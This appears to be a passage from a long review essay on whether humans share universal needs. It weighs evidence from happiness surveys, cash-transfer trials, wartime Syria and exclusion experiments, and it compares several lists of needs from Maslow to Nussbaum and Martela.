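In a city, people who run out of cash soon run out of food. Rana, a pavement dweller in Calcutta, earned about 100 rupees a day driving a rented taxi and spent half on food. He had no herd to provide milk if he earned nothing for a week. This would explain why income mattered so much in Calcutta.

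Gallup's questions about basic needs don't fully separate lacking money from lacking necessities either. Two of the three ask whether people had enough *money* for food and for shelter. A herder who ate well from her own animals could truthfully say she sometimes had no money for food, and the 123-country study would count her basic needs as unmet. Such answers would weaken the measured link between basic needs and life evaluation in rural areas.

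In Scientific American's *Societies with Little Money Are among the Happiest on Earth*, Galbraith writes that the communities he studied are not poor in the sense of lacking basic necessities. That is probably true of many of them, but the research paper reports that some struggle to meet basic needs and stay healthy. It gives no figures on hunger, so we can't tell whether the communities with high life satisfaction are also the ones with enough to eat.

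### Can company and respect make up for hardship?

If the benefits of meeting different needs mostly add up, as Tay and Diener found, good relationships could offset some material deprivation. The Calcutta groups provide a rough test of this because their incomes were similar. Sex workers had the best housing but were less satisfied with their lives than slum dwellers, who lived in established communities and were happier with their families. Stigma and separation from relatives could explain the difference, but so could the work itself. Biswas-Diener writes in *It's Bliss In Belgachia* that even the sex workers often found comfort in their children and one another.

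A later study of homeless people found a similar pattern in feelings. According to the World Database of Happiness, pavement dwellers in Calcutta reported more good feelings than bad (a balance of +0.46), while users of homeless services in Fresno, California, reported more bad than good (−0.24). The highest balance, +0.67, was in Dignity Village, a self-governed tent camp in Portland, Oregon. Company and control over their own affairs may have helped the residents, but cheerful people may also be more likely to join such a camp.

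Income was still linked to life satisfaction, however. Among the 54 people in Calcutta with complete answers, the correlation was 0.53, and it fell only to 0.52 after Biswas-Diener and Diener allowed for satisfaction with family, friends and oneself.

People's own explanations only partly support this reading. Miñarro, Reyes-García and colleagues (2021) found in *Happy without money* that people who used little money mostly credited their happiness to activities in contact with nature, while people who used more money named social and economic reasons. In the three Indigenous societies studied in *Happy just because*, where life satisfaction was only slightly above neutral, people commonly cited health as a reason and cited social life less often. Many satisfied people gave no detailed reason.

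### Wanting less

People may also be satisfied because they want little that money can buy. In Calcutta, people's incomes had almost no correlation with how satisfied they were with them (0.10), so they did not seem to judge their earnings by the amount alone. The Amish, who reject many consumer goods on principle, were more satisfied with their incomes than the Maasai or the Inughuit.

If low aspirations were the main reason for high scores, satisfaction should fall once people see how others live. Vittersø asked 19 Inughuit about their lives in 1989 and 1990, before their village had electricity or television, and they averaged 5.0, the same as the much larger later sample. By contrast, *Happiness really does come for free*, in the McGill Reporter, says Miñarro's team found lower happiness where people used more money, as in urban Bangladesh. But McGill University's version of the same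 announcement says that outside standards of comparison did not seem to lower well-being. City life also differs from village life in many other ways, such as crowding and the need to pay rent, so lower happiness in cities is weak evidence about aspirations.

### Getting used to deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raise the more troubling possibility that people who see no way out of hardship learn to want only what they can get. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. Sen's best-known example is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen thought the widows had learned not to regard their own ill health as worth complaining about.

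Having modest aspirations differs from giving up hope of something one needs. An Amish farmer who doesn't want a car loses nothing he needs. A mother who has stopped hoping for clean water may be just as content, but she still needs it, because her children fall ill without it. Nussbaum therefore argues that governments should look at what people are actually able to do and be, such as whether they can live a life of normal length, and not rely on how satisfied they are.

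The people surveyed in Calcutta had adapted to poverty only partly, if at all. Their life satisfaction was slightly negative, and lower among those with less money. But they rated their food generously, which may reflect some adaptation, since at least one of them recalled not having eaten the day before. Of the 73 people who listed recent memories, 20 mentioned poor health, and 10 mentioned the death of a friend or relative in the past year.

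The extra measures among the Maasai and Inughuit can't settle whether people report good lives because they have adapted to poverty. People who have adapted really feel content, and both their friends and a researcher who visits at random times will notice their contentment.

Outsiders can also overuse the idea of adaptation. They could dismiss any poor person's good report as adaptation, and no answer the person gave could prove otherwise. Biswas-Diener and Diener warn of a "focusing illusion", in which observers think only about the poverty in a person's life. Sabera, one of the slum dwellers, shared a single room with six relatives and had lost two young daughters. She said that her son gave her the most joy. An observer can't tell from that answer whether she had lowered her hopes or simply loved her son.

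### Measuring harm as well as satisfaction

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure whether people's needs are met without asking about money or satisfaction. They could record what people eat, weigh and measure their children, and count how many children die. If satisfied communities turned out to be well fed and healthy, their low cash income would be a misleading sign of deprivation, and they would have no deprivation to adapt to. If their children were stunted and often died, adaptation would be a much more likely explanation.

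Researchers could test the role of aspirations by asking people what they would need for a good life, then asking again after a road or market arrives. To test whether company makes up for hardship, they could compare equally hungry neighbours who have different amounts of support. They could also have people in every community rate the same description of a fictional person's life, which would show whether Guatemalans simply give higher numbers than Zimbabweans.

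The choice of communities and participants also matters. Galbraith and colleagues used sites chosen for research on climate change, not for how happy their residents were. But the project excluded villages where aid donors were heavily involved and those with 20 or fewer households, and it interviewed only heads of households. In Calcutta, the researchers found participants through local contacts, political groups and charities, and they met the Amish mainly through personal introductions. None of the samples included people who had left these communities or had died of hunger or disease.

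These cases are good evidence that people can be highly satisfied without a high cash income, but much weaker evidence against universal needs. To challenge the claim that everyone needs food or company, researchers would have to find a community where people who lack one of these fare as well as neighbours who have it. None of these studies made that comparison directly. The Calcutta study came closest, and it found that people with less money and people less happy with their families were less satisfied with their lives.

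## Does meeting a need cause well-being to rise?

Meeting a need probably raises well-being, but only some of the six needs have good experimental evidence. Many trials show that giving money to poor people makes them somewhat happier. There is almost no such evidence for respect, the need most closely linked to enjoyment in the 123-country study. In the cash trials, extra money also seems to improve people's feelings about as much as their judgements of their lives, which complicates the split between material and psychosocial needs.

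### Why a single survey cannot show cause

If people with friends they can count on enjoy their days more, their friends may be the reason. But cheerful people are also better company, so they may find friends more easily. Researchers call this reverse causation, and it could apply to most of the needs. Ou-Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Blood donation and subjective wellbeing*, note that helping others may make people happier, and that happier people may then help more. McGuire, Bach-Mortensen and Kaiser (2020), in *The impact of cash transfers on subjective wellbeing and mental health*, point out that poor mental health may cause and prolong poverty.

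A third factor, such as good health or an easy temperament, could also bring people both friends and enjoyment, and people having a good day can answer questions about both more positively.

Following the same people over time can show whether a need was met before well-being rose, but not whether something else caused both. If someone gains autonomy in March and becomes more satisfied by September, the rise in satisfaction cannot have caused the earlier gain in autonomy, but a new job in February might have caused both.

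Random assignment deals with all of these objections. If a lottery decides who gets money, the winners and losers have the same temperament, health and mood on average before the first payment, so any large difference that appears later probably comes from the money. But researchers can't hand out respect or friends as easily as cash, which is largely why the evidence is so uneven across needs.

### Cash in poorer countries

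*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combined 45 studies of 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. After two years on average, recipients scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than non-recipients on subjective well-being and 0.07 higher on mental health. If ladder scores have a standard deviation of 2 steps, 0.13 standard deviations is about a quarter of a step. A randomly chosen recipient would be happier than a randomly chosen non-recipient about 54 times in 100.

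The effect is small, but the payments were also small, averaging $38 a month after adjustment for local prices in the 2020 version of the analysis, which covered 37 studies. Larger payments had larger effects, and each doubling of income added about 0.10 standard deviations. That is close to the survey figure for low-income countries, 0.26 ladder steps per doubling, or 0.13 standard deviations on the same assumption. The comparison is rough because the trial figure mixes well-being with depression. Still, if reverse causation explained most of the link between income and well-being, giving people money should have had a much smaller effect.

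Fifteen of the 37 studies did not randomize, but they found effects of about the same size. The gains faded slowly, by about 0.015 standard deviations a year. There was little sign on average that the money reduced the happiness of neighbours who got none, but only four trials measured this, and their estimates ranged from −0.19 to +0.08.

None of this shows that food and shelter raised well-being, because people can spend cash on anything. Kilburn, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Paying for Happiness*, looked for the mechanism in Malawi, where a government programme paid very poor households. They followed 3,365 households in village clusters, and half the clusters were randomly selected to start receiving money. After a year of payments, the heads of the paid households were more satisfied with life and more likely to expect a better future. But food security alone did not explain the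 gain, and neither did consumption, resilience or hopefulness. Perhaps money helps a little in many ways, or the survey measured each of these factors too crudely.

In *Evaluating a ‘UBI Plus’ Intervention*, households that received both cash and help with community organizing said the cash had mainly helped with material needs (subsistence and safety), though some also named psychological needs. These are the households' own accounts, and there was no comparison group.

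### $10,000 in seven countries

If money raises well-being by meeting needs, it should do more for people who have more unmet needs. Dwyer and Dunn (2022) tested this in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*. Anonymous donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, while a control group received nothing. Recipients in the lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in the higher-income ones. The effects lasted at least six months, according to a commentary on the study, *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*.

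The same pattern appeared within countries. According to the column *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*, people who earned $10,000 a year gained twice as much well-being from the gift as people who earned $100,000. This supports the idea that needs matter, but the difference is smaller than it would be if well-being rose with the logarithm of income. The gift doubles the poorer person's income for a year and raises the richer person's by 10 per cent, which is about a seventh of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so the poorer person should gain about seven times as much.

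One possible reason is that people enjoy receiving a gift whatever its size. The 2020 meta-analysis offers slight evidence for this, because its model predicted a gain even for tiny payments. McGuire and colleagues suggest that being chosen might make people feel lucky, although they add that the result could come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

The "reporting function" in the commentary is the unobservable way a person turns a feeling into a number. If well-off people already give scores near the top of the scale, they have little room to report an improvement. In that case, the true difference in improvement between rich and poor recipients would be even smaller than it looks.

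### Cash in rich countries

Extra money improves well-being in rich countries, though it seems to help less there than in poorer ones. Romero et al. (2021) found that economic programmes improved psychological well-being by 0.115 standard deviations in low- and middle-income countries and by 0.067 in high-income ones. Part of that difference arose because the two groups of countries ran different kinds of programme.

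Trials of regular payments in rich countries have had conflicting results. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* reports on a trial in Stockton, California, and *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers* reports on one with low-income American mothers of newborns. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied low-income adults in Texas and Illinois. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) report on a German trial in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, which they updated in 2026.

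| Trial | Monthly payment | People | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton | $500 or nothing, for two years | 131 paid, 200 not | Less mental distress |
| American mothers | $333 or $20 | 1,000 in total | No clear gain in the first three years |
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 or $50, for three years | 1,000 and 2,000 | Gain in the first year only |
| Germany | €1,200 or nothing, for three years | 107 and 1,580 | Gain that persisted 18 months after the last payment |

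In Texas and Illinois, the payments raised household income by about 40 per cent. Well-being improved in the first year, but by the third year recipients scored no higher than the control group. In the post *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, Eva Vivalt considers it a strong contender that recipients got used to the money, but lists several other explanations. Recipients may have expected the money to change their lives more than it did. Incomes also rose in both groups, so the payments mattered less over time, and the first year coincided with the worst of the pandemic.

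*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments greatly improved food security at first, but that this gain was also short-lived. If the gains in well-being and food security faded together, the reason may be that the money stopped helping people meet their needs, rather than that they got used to having them met.

The German trial, whose participants were 21 to 40 years old, lived alone when they joined and had modest incomes, found much larger effects. General life satisfaction rose by 0.35 standard deviations relative to the control group (plausible range 0.19 to 0.51). The survey figure for high-income countries, 0.31 steps per doubling, would predict a gain of only about 0.11 standard deviations in Germany and 0.08 in the American trial. The American trial could easily have missed an effect that small, so the German result is the one that needs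 explaining.

Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that their participants had more control over the money, since they could decide alone how to spend it, while the American payments went to households with three members on average. The German recipients also kept working as much as before, and had better public health insurance and welfare to fall back on. These explanations are plausible, but the two trials differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered. To test whether control did, researchers would have to randomly assign the same sum per head to individuals and to whole households.

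The German trial also has weaknesses. Only 107 people received the money, and the researchers had not listed the well-being questions in advance as outcomes to test. More than two million people had applied, so some people in the control group may have been disappointed to miss out. The researchers argue that neither disappointment nor participants' wish to please them explains the results, and both do seem unlikely explanations for an effect that persists for 18 months after the last payment.

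### Did the money change judgements more than feelings?

In surveys, income correlates much more strongly with how people evaluate their lives than with how they feel. If these correlations reflect the effect of money, giving people cash should improve their life evaluations much more than their feelings.

In Germany, life satisfaction rose by 0.35 standard deviations, and scores on the WHO-5, a short mood questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression, rose by 0.32. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Vivalt and colleagues found that life satisfaction and the balance of good and bad feelings both rose in the first year and then faded.

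The evidence from poorer countries is less helpful for separating life satisfaction from feelings. Dwyer and Dunn's main figures are for happiness as a whole, and the meta-analysis used a measure of subjective well-being that combines life satisfaction with happiness and positive feelings. The meta-analysis did find a smaller effect on mental health, which studies mostly measured through depression and distress, than on subjective well-being. This at least fits the weak link between income and negative feelings in surveys.

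Trials and surveys may disagree because they compare different people. Much of the survey pattern comes from differences between rich and poor countries, while a trial compares people in the same country. Gallup's yes-or-no questions may also miss improvements that a longer mood questionnaire picks up.

The German recipients saved more than a third of the money, spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends and felt more autonomous. Few of them were probably short of food. A cash trial therefore tests the effect of money rather than the effect of meeting material needs, and some of the improvement in feelings may have come from psychosocial needs that the money helped to meet. If so, the split between material and psychosocial needs would still hold, but it would be a poor guide to what happens when governments give people cash.

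### When several needs collapse at once

Researchers cannot ethically deprive people of food or safety, but they can study people who lose them in war. *The impact of the Syrian conflict on population well-being* (Cheung, Kube and colleagues, 2020) used Gallup interviews with 11,452 Syrians between 2008 and 2015, before and after the conflict began in 2011.

| | 2008 | 2010 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
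| Lacked money for food in the past year | 16% | – | 57% | 48% |
| Lacked money for shelter in the past year | 14% | 26% | 44% | 34% |
| Had someone to count on | 71% | 93% | 59% | 46% |
| Treated with respect yesterday | 81% | 88% | 61% | 57% |
| Satisfied with freedom to choose | 66% | 65% | 46% | 45% |
| Average ladder step | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Positive feelings yesterday | 63% | 51% | 38% | 36% |
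| Negative feelings yesterday | 38% | 26% | 65% | 62% |

In wartime Syria, life evaluation fell by 1.1 standard deviations, about twice the usual drop after a bereavement. Feelings also worsened sharply, so there is no sign that the two diverged under these conditions. Syria's decline was the worst among 163 countries, including others at war, on 11 of the 13 measures that Cheung and colleagues examined.

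Syrians' ladder scores fell so far between 2008 and 2013 that it is hard to believe temperament fixes well-being. But about a third of the fall had already happened by 2010, before the war, so something else was making Syrians less satisfied. Their discontent might even have contributed to the uprising. The war is also poor evidence about any single need, because it took nearly everything from Syrians at once. None of the 13 measures covered safety, although Syrians had plainly lost it.

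Syrians whose families had been displaced, injured, bereaved or deprived of income by the war had more trouble affording food and shelter than other Syrians, but their well-being was otherwise no lower. This doesn't fit a simple account in which each person suffers from their own unmet needs. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the damage spread across the whole country. Alternatively, the worst affected people may have died or fled, so Gallup could not interview them.

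Before the war, Syrians with someone to count on reported better well-being than those without, but this advantage also largely disappeared during the conflict. Friends who have lost their own homes and incomes can't offer much help. The benefits of meeting different needs may therefore add up in ordinary conditions, as Tay and Diener found, but not in a catastrophe.

### Exclusion and company

Psychologists can test the effect of social needs by experiment, because they can briefly exclude people without doing lasting harm. In Cyberball, a computer game that Kipling Williams and his colleagues introduced in 2000, a participant throws a virtual ball with two players who appear to be people but are controlled by a program. The program includes some participants throughout the game and stops throwing the ball to others after a few turns. Immediately afterwards, the people it leaves out report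 a worse mood and less sense of belonging than those it includes. Since chance decides who is left out, a cheerful temperament can't explain the difference.

This is convincing evidence that exclusion hurts, but only over a few minutes and among strangers. It is weak evidence on whether people judge their lives differently after years without a friend who would help in an emergency. Being ignored is also disrespectful, so the game can't separate the effect of lacking company from the effect of lacking respect.

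Trials that give people more company are harder to find. *Effectiveness of a team-level participatory approach aimed at improving sustainable employability* tested a programme for teams of long-term care workers. Over a year, satisfaction of the need for relatedness rose slightly in the programme group, from 23.1 to 23.4, and fell in the control group, from 24.1 to 22.3. Most of the effect comes from the control group's decline, which may be partly due to chance, because that group started about a point higher and scores that are high by chance tend to fall back. Even if the effect is real, it shows only that an employer can protect relatedness at work, and doesn't tell us whether doing so makes people happier.

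In the German cash trial, recipients spent more time with friends, but their satisfaction with their social lives rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

### Autonomy, mastery and respect

Martela and Ryan stress that the evidence for autonomy, competence and relatedness comes from around the world, but this doesn't show whether meeting these needs causes well-being to rise. If happiness makes people feel more competent everywhere, that alone would produce the same correlation in every country. Diary studies help a little because they compare each person with themselves, which rules out stable differences in temperament. They can't rule out that a good day raises both the need satisfaction and the well-being a person reports.

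In a trial in Guangzhou, China, Ou-Yang and colleagues randomly divided 601 blood donors into two groups. Both later received a questionnaire, but one group's began with a message thanking donors and telling them that their blood had saved lives. The message increased donors' satisfaction of the three psychological needs but had no direct effect on their well-being.

The researchers also report an indirect effect, in which the message raised need satisfaction, especially competence, and people whose needs were better satisfied also reported higher well-being. Only the message was randomly assigned, so this does not prove that competence makes people happier. The link between need satisfaction and well-being is a correlation between two sets of answers on the same questionnaire, with all the problems of a single survey. A safer reading is that one short message was too weak to test the theory.

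The evidence that autonomy raises well-being is somewhat stronger. The German payments raised recipients' sense of autonomy by 0.32 standard deviations and also raised their life satisfaction. But the money also let them save, spend more time with friends and perhaps sleep more, so it is unclear how much of the gain in life satisfaction came from autonomy. The researchers measured autonomy with one question, which they had not asked before the payments began.

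The American payments did not improve the quality of people's jobs or significantly increase the number of degrees they earned, so they provide little evidence about mastery. Even indirect evidence about respect is scarce. Respect fell in Syria along with everything else, and exclusion experiments change it only as a side effect.

### Grades for the six needs

None of the needs in the table below has a strong grade. That grade would require several randomized trials, in both rich and poor countries, that change how well the need itself is met and measure well-being at least weeks later.

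| Need | Best causal evidence | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | Many cash trials in poorer countries, with an average gain of 0.13 standard deviations | Cash buys more than food and shelter | Moderate to strong |
| Safety | Collapse of well-being in wartime Syria | Other needs collapsed too, and the study did not measure safety | Moderate for war, weak for ordinary crime |
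| Social support | Exclusion experiments | They last minutes and involve strangers | Moderate for brief feelings, weak for life evaluation |
| Autonomy | German cash trial, which raised both autonomy and life satisfaction | Money changed much else, and the trial took place in one rich country | Weak to moderate |
| Mastery | Message of thanks to Chinese blood donors | No direct effect on well-being | Weak |
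| Respect | Exclusion experiments, indirectly | No trial here changed respect alone | Very weak |

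## Which list of needs does the evidence support?

The evidence broadly supports physical needs (such as food, shelter and health), safety, close relationships and autonomy. It partly supports competence and respect, and leaves open whether everyone needs meaning, novelty or the chance to help others. Safety is in the first group because people who lack it can be seriously harmed, though its correlations with well-being would not be enough to include it.

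### Criteria in self-determination theory

Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, set out nine criteria that any new candidate would have to meet. Five of them are fundamental:

- Psychological: the need concerns how the mind works, not the body.
- Essential: satisfying it adds to well-being, and frustrating it leads to problems such as depression.
- Inherent: it evolved because meeting it gave people an advantage.
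- Distinct: it is not a by-product of other needs or a reaction to their frustration.
- Universal: it affects everyone, whatever their culture or personality and however much they want it.

The other four follow from these. Meeting the need should affect many parts of life, and people should be able to describe what meeting it is like. They should also look for ways to meet it, and the need should help explain why some families, schools and workplaces are better for people than others.

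The requirement that a need be psychological only limits what the theory covers. It excludes food, which people die without, so autonomy, competence and relatedness can't be a complete list of what humans need. The evolutionary requirement is very hard to test. One study found that people whose psychological needs were better satisfied had more grey matter in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward, but experience can also change the brain, so this doesn't show that the needs evolved.

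Candidate needs mostly fail because they don't seem distinct or essential. Vansteenkiste and colleagues leave out self-esteem because people worry about their worth mainly when their other needs are frustrated, and because meeting those needs raises self-esteem. They treat the desire for power similarly, since someone who lacks autonomy may seek power to make up for it. This is plausible, but it is hard to establish which comes first, because people with high self-esteem may also find it easier to make friends and learn skills.

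Helping others fell short as a basic need for a different reason. Martela and Ryan had shown that people who feel they have a positive impact on others report higher well-being, even after allowing for the three established needs. But feeling that one has a negative impact did not predict ill-being once they allowed for frustration of those three needs. They concluded that helping others may improve well-being without being a basic need.

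That test seems too strict, because harming people is different from having no chance to help them. A retired man whom nobody asks for anything may be missing something he needs, even though he has not hurt anyone. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) mention newer questionnaires that distinguish a frustrated need from one that merely goes unfulfilled, and these could better test cases like his.

### Needs as what people must have to avoid harm

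The philosopher David Wiggins proposed a different test in the 1980s. Roughly, a person needs something if they will be harmed without it, however their circumstances might realistically and acceptably change. A nurse who could get to work just as well by bus as by car needs some way of getting there, but not a car in particular. She does need food, because no realistic change would let her do without it.

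Len Doyal and Ian Gough built a full list on this idea in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). They define serious harm as being unable to take part in the life of one's society. Avoiding it requires physical health and autonomy, meaning the ability to make informed choices and act on them. They then list what health and autonomy depend on in every society, including food and clean water, housing, health care, education, close relationships, and physical and economic security.

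This approach lets researchers measure many harms, such as stunted growth, without asking people how satisfied they are. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as serious harm. Most people would agree that malnutrition does, but it is much less clear how little respect a person can live with before they come to harm.

Martela (2024) combines the two approaches in *Being as Having, Loving, and Doing*. He counts something as a need only if satisfying it makes people feel and function better, frustrating it makes them feel and function worse, and both hold in every culture, whatever a person's preferences. Needs can be physical under this definition, so the need for food qualifies.

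### Why safety is such a weak predictor

Safety correlated only weakly with all three parts of well-being in the 123-country study, though few people would say humans can do without it. One reason for the weak correlations is that the safety measure gives a stolen bicycle the same weight as a stabbing, which is much rarer.

Suppose that 3 per cent of people were badly assaulted last year, and that each of them stands two steps lower on the ladder as a result. Suppose also that 40 per cent of people count as having an unmet need for safety, most of them because of petty theft or unease after dark, which doesn't affect their ladder score. People in the unmet group then stand only 0.15 steps lower on average (3/40 × 2). If ladder scores have a standard deviation of 2 steps, the correlation is

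0.15 / 2 × √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.04

A question that identified only the assault victims would raise the correlation to about 0.17, but safety would still explain just 3 per cent of the variance, even though assault lowers victims' ratings by two steps on the ladder.

Adaptation probably hides some of the harm as well. People in a dangerous district may avoid being robbed by staying home after dark, but a question about theft doesn't measure the freedom they lose. Surveys also leave out murder victims, who suffer the worst harm.

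Supporters of self-determination theory explain the desire for security differently. Vansteenkiste and colleagues say that this desire typically becomes noticeable when other needs are frustrated, for example by controlling or uncaring people. They accept that humans have a physical need for safety, but regard it as a "deficit need", which people notice only when they lack it.

An experiment they cite shows where the two approaches differ. People who were led to expect economic trouble felt less autonomous and competent, which explained why their well-being fell. If a need must be distinct from other needs, this result is evidence against calling economic security a need, because it seems to affect well-being through autonomy and competence. If a need is anything people must have to avoid harm, the result makes no difference, because food also affects well-being through something else, the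 energy it supplies, and people still need it.

Correlations are therefore a poor way to decide what belongs on a list of needs. Martela includes oxygen among the physical needs, but everyone Gallup interviewed had enough of it, so it would explain none of the differences in their well-being. Television ownership correlates closely with countries' average ladder scores, although nobody needs a television to avoid harm. A weak correlation counts against including something only if many people lack it and the survey questions identify those people. Gallup's questions about respect and autonomy come closer to meeting these conditions than its questions about safety do.

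### Ten candidates in the United States and South Korea

In a 2001 study that Vansteenkiste and colleagues summarize, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues asked people in the United States and South Korea to recall their most satisfying events and rate how strongly they had experienced each of ten candidate needs during them: autonomy, competence, relatedness, self-esteem, security, pleasure, self-actualization, physical thriving, popularity, and money or luxury.

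Autonomy, competence and relatedness came near the top in both countries, and each was related to how people felt during the event. Self-esteem also scored high. Money, popularity, physical thriving and self-actualization mattered less. If people had given high ratings to everything about a happy memory, money and popularity should have scored high too, so the result is decent evidence that some candidate needs matter more than others.

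But the method favours needs that people notice when they are met. Few people would name a month without burglary or illness as the most satisfying event of their year. Sheldon and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also asking about unsatisfying events, and the three needs again ranked high. The unsatisfying events that survey respondents recall, though, are usually far milder than famine or war.

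Asking people what they want produces a different list. Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, surveyed 15,915 people about the motives in the revised evolutionary pyramid described earlier, plus avoiding disease. In Brazil before the pandemic, for example, caring for family averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and finding a partner averaged 3.2. Most needs lists don't mention caring for family separately, so it is a candidate need that psychologists may have neglected. The survey can't show that it is a need, because it measured what people care about and not how they fare without it. The samples were also not representative, and many included university students.

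### Comparing six lists

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef developed a list of nine needs with colleagues from several Latin American countries, Canada and Sweden. The list, published in *Human Scale Development* (Max-Neef, 1991), puts staying alive first but does not otherwise rank the needs. Martela adapts the work of the sociologist Erik Allardt and sorts needs into having (physical needs and safety), loving (social needs) and doing (autonomy and competence). He adds a fourth category, being, for feelings and life evaluation. The surveys treat these as well-being itself, so they are not needs in the sense used here.

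The table also includes Nussbaum's ten "central capabilities", which are things that she thinks every person should be able to do or be.

| Theme | Maslow | Ryff | Self-determination theory | Max-Neef | Nussbaum | Martela |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, shelter, health | Physiological needs | – | – | Subsistence | Life; bodily health | Physical needs |
| Safety | Safety | – | – | Protection | Bodily integrity | Safety |
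| Close relationships | Love | Good relations | Relatedness | Affection | Affiliation; emotions | Relatedness |
| Respect and acceptance | Esteem | Self-acceptance (partly) | – | Identity (partly) | Affiliation | Inclusion |
| Skill and understanding | Esteem (partly) | Mastery | Competence | Understanding; creation | Senses, imagination and thought | Competence |
| A say over one's life | Left open | Autonomy | Autonomy | Freedom; participation | Practical reason; control over one's environment | Autonomy |
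| Growth or purpose | Self-actualization | Personal growth; purpose | – | – | – | Meaning, as part of being |
| Play and leisure | – | – | – | Idleness | Play | – |
| Helping others | – | Good relations (partly) | – | – | Affiliation (partly) | Prosociality |

Some of these matches are loose. One of Nussbaum's capabilities, living with concern for animals, plants and nature, has no close equivalent on the other lists.

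All six lists include close relationships. Love, affection and relatedness differ mostly in name, and so do mastery and competence. Food and safety are blank under Ryff and self-determination theory because both lists cover only psychological matters. The lists disagree more seriously about purpose, play and helping others.

Theories sometimes use the same word to mean different things. In Ryff's account, autonomy includes resisting pressure from other people, while in self-determination theory it only means acting willingly.

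The lists also differ on what it takes to meet a need. A woman may feel safe in a city where many women are attacked. A questionnaire about feelings would record her need for safety as met, but Nussbaum would ask whether she can move around without being attacked. Martela recommends measuring both, for example by asking people how safe they feel and counting crimes. That seems right, because how safe people feel doesn't always match how much danger they are in.

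The six lists were not all developed independently, so their similarity is weaker evidence than six separate findings would be. Martela took autonomy and competence directly from self-determination theory, and Max-Neef knew Maslow's work. Most of the authors also trained in Europe or North America, and Martela acknowledges this limitation in his own case. The overlap with Max-Neef's list is a little more informative, because he and his colleagues started from poverty and debt in Latin America rather than from psychological questionnaires. But Max-Neef admits that there is too little evidence to be certain that his nine needs are the same in every culture and period. He also thinks that identity and freedom probably became needs later in human evolution than the others.

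### Candidates that the 123-country study left out

Health is the most obvious omission. There is a very strong case for including it if needs are whatever people must have to avoid serious harm, because illness can disable or kill people anywhere. Poor physical health also makes other needs harder to meet. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe an experiment that limited people's sleep to five hours a night. Participants had less energy after the first night, and after three nights their psychological needs were also less well satisfied. Frustrated psychological needs may in turn harm sleep, since people who had them reported worse sleep two years later.

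Meaning is harder to classify. Ryff includes purpose in life, but supporters of self-determination theory think meaning results from meeting other needs. Martela and Ryan cite evidence that purpose in life is a better predictor of how long people live than life satisfaction is. This suggests that purpose affects more than how people feel, although healthy people may find it easier to have a purpose. To show that meaning is a separate need, researchers would have to find people who lack meaning but whose other needs are met, and check whether they come to harm.

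Helping others has better experimental support than most other candidate needs. Martela cites survey evidence from 136 countries and experiments on four continents in which helping others improved well-being. But this shows only that helping is good for people, not that they need it. A holiday also makes people happier, and few would say that everyone needs one. To show that helping is a need, researchers would also need evidence on how people fare when they have no chance to help anyone.

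Researchers have also proposed novelty and morality as needs. Two teams reached different conclusions about whether everyone benefits from novelty. One found that its effects did not depend on how much people liked new things, while the other found some evidence that they depended on people's openness to new experiences. In research on morality, people often recalled feeling moral in their best moments, and feeling moral helped predict their feelings even after researchers accounted for the three established needs. Vansteenkiste and colleagues consider the evidence for both promising but not decisive. They also suggest that some proposed needs might be part of an existing one. For instance, relatedness could include both giving and receiving care.

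### A graded list

In the table below, broad support means that people in many cultures who lack something come to serious harm or report lower well-being, and that it doesn't appear to be just a result of meeting other needs. Partial support means that a need's link with well-being recurs across cultures, but either there is little evidence that lacking it does lasting harm or it may be part of another need. The remaining candidates are open.

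| Need | Support | Main reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, shelter and health | Broad | Severe lack causes illness and death everywhere | How much is enough |
| Safety | Broad | Violence injures and kills people everywhere | Ordinary crime barely predicts well-being |
| Close relationships | Broad | On all six lists; rejection goes with depression and earlier death | Few long experiments |
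| Autonomy | Broad | Linked to well-being in most countries tested | How much its importance varies |
| Competence | Partial | Linked to well-being in many countries | Weak evidence that it causes well-being |
| Respect | Partial | Best predictor of positive feelings in 123 countries | May be part of relationships; almost no causal evidence |
| Helping others | Open | Improves well-being in experiments | No clear harm to people who don't help |
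| Meaning | Open | Purpose predicts longer life | May result from meeting other needs |
| Novelty | Open | Adds to well-being in early studies | May depend on personality |
| Morality | Open | Common in people's best moments | Few tests across cultures |
| Play and leisure | Open | On Max-Neef's and Nussbaum's lists | Little direct testing as a separate need |

Autonomy and competence get similar grades. Both are associated with well-being in people of many ages and cultures. Girls in Malawi whose psychological needs were better satisfied tended to have higher self-esteem, even if they lacked food or clean water. Autonomy gets the higher grade mainly because a person who loses it can lose the ability to meet every other need. Prison guards, for example, can decide whether a prisoner eats, whom he sees and what he learns.

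The grades reflect whether something belongs on the list, not how well researchers have shown that meeting it raises well-being. Safety has broad support because violence undoubtedly causes physical harm, even though no trial has isolated safety's effect on well-being.

Competence and respect could move up if long-term studies showed that people deteriorate without them even when their other needs are met. Respect might instead be dropped as a separate entry, since Martela classes being respected as a form of inclusion. To test whether respect is a separate need, a study would have to find people who are loved and accepted but not respected, such as a grandmother whose family adores her but ignores her opinions, and see how they fare.

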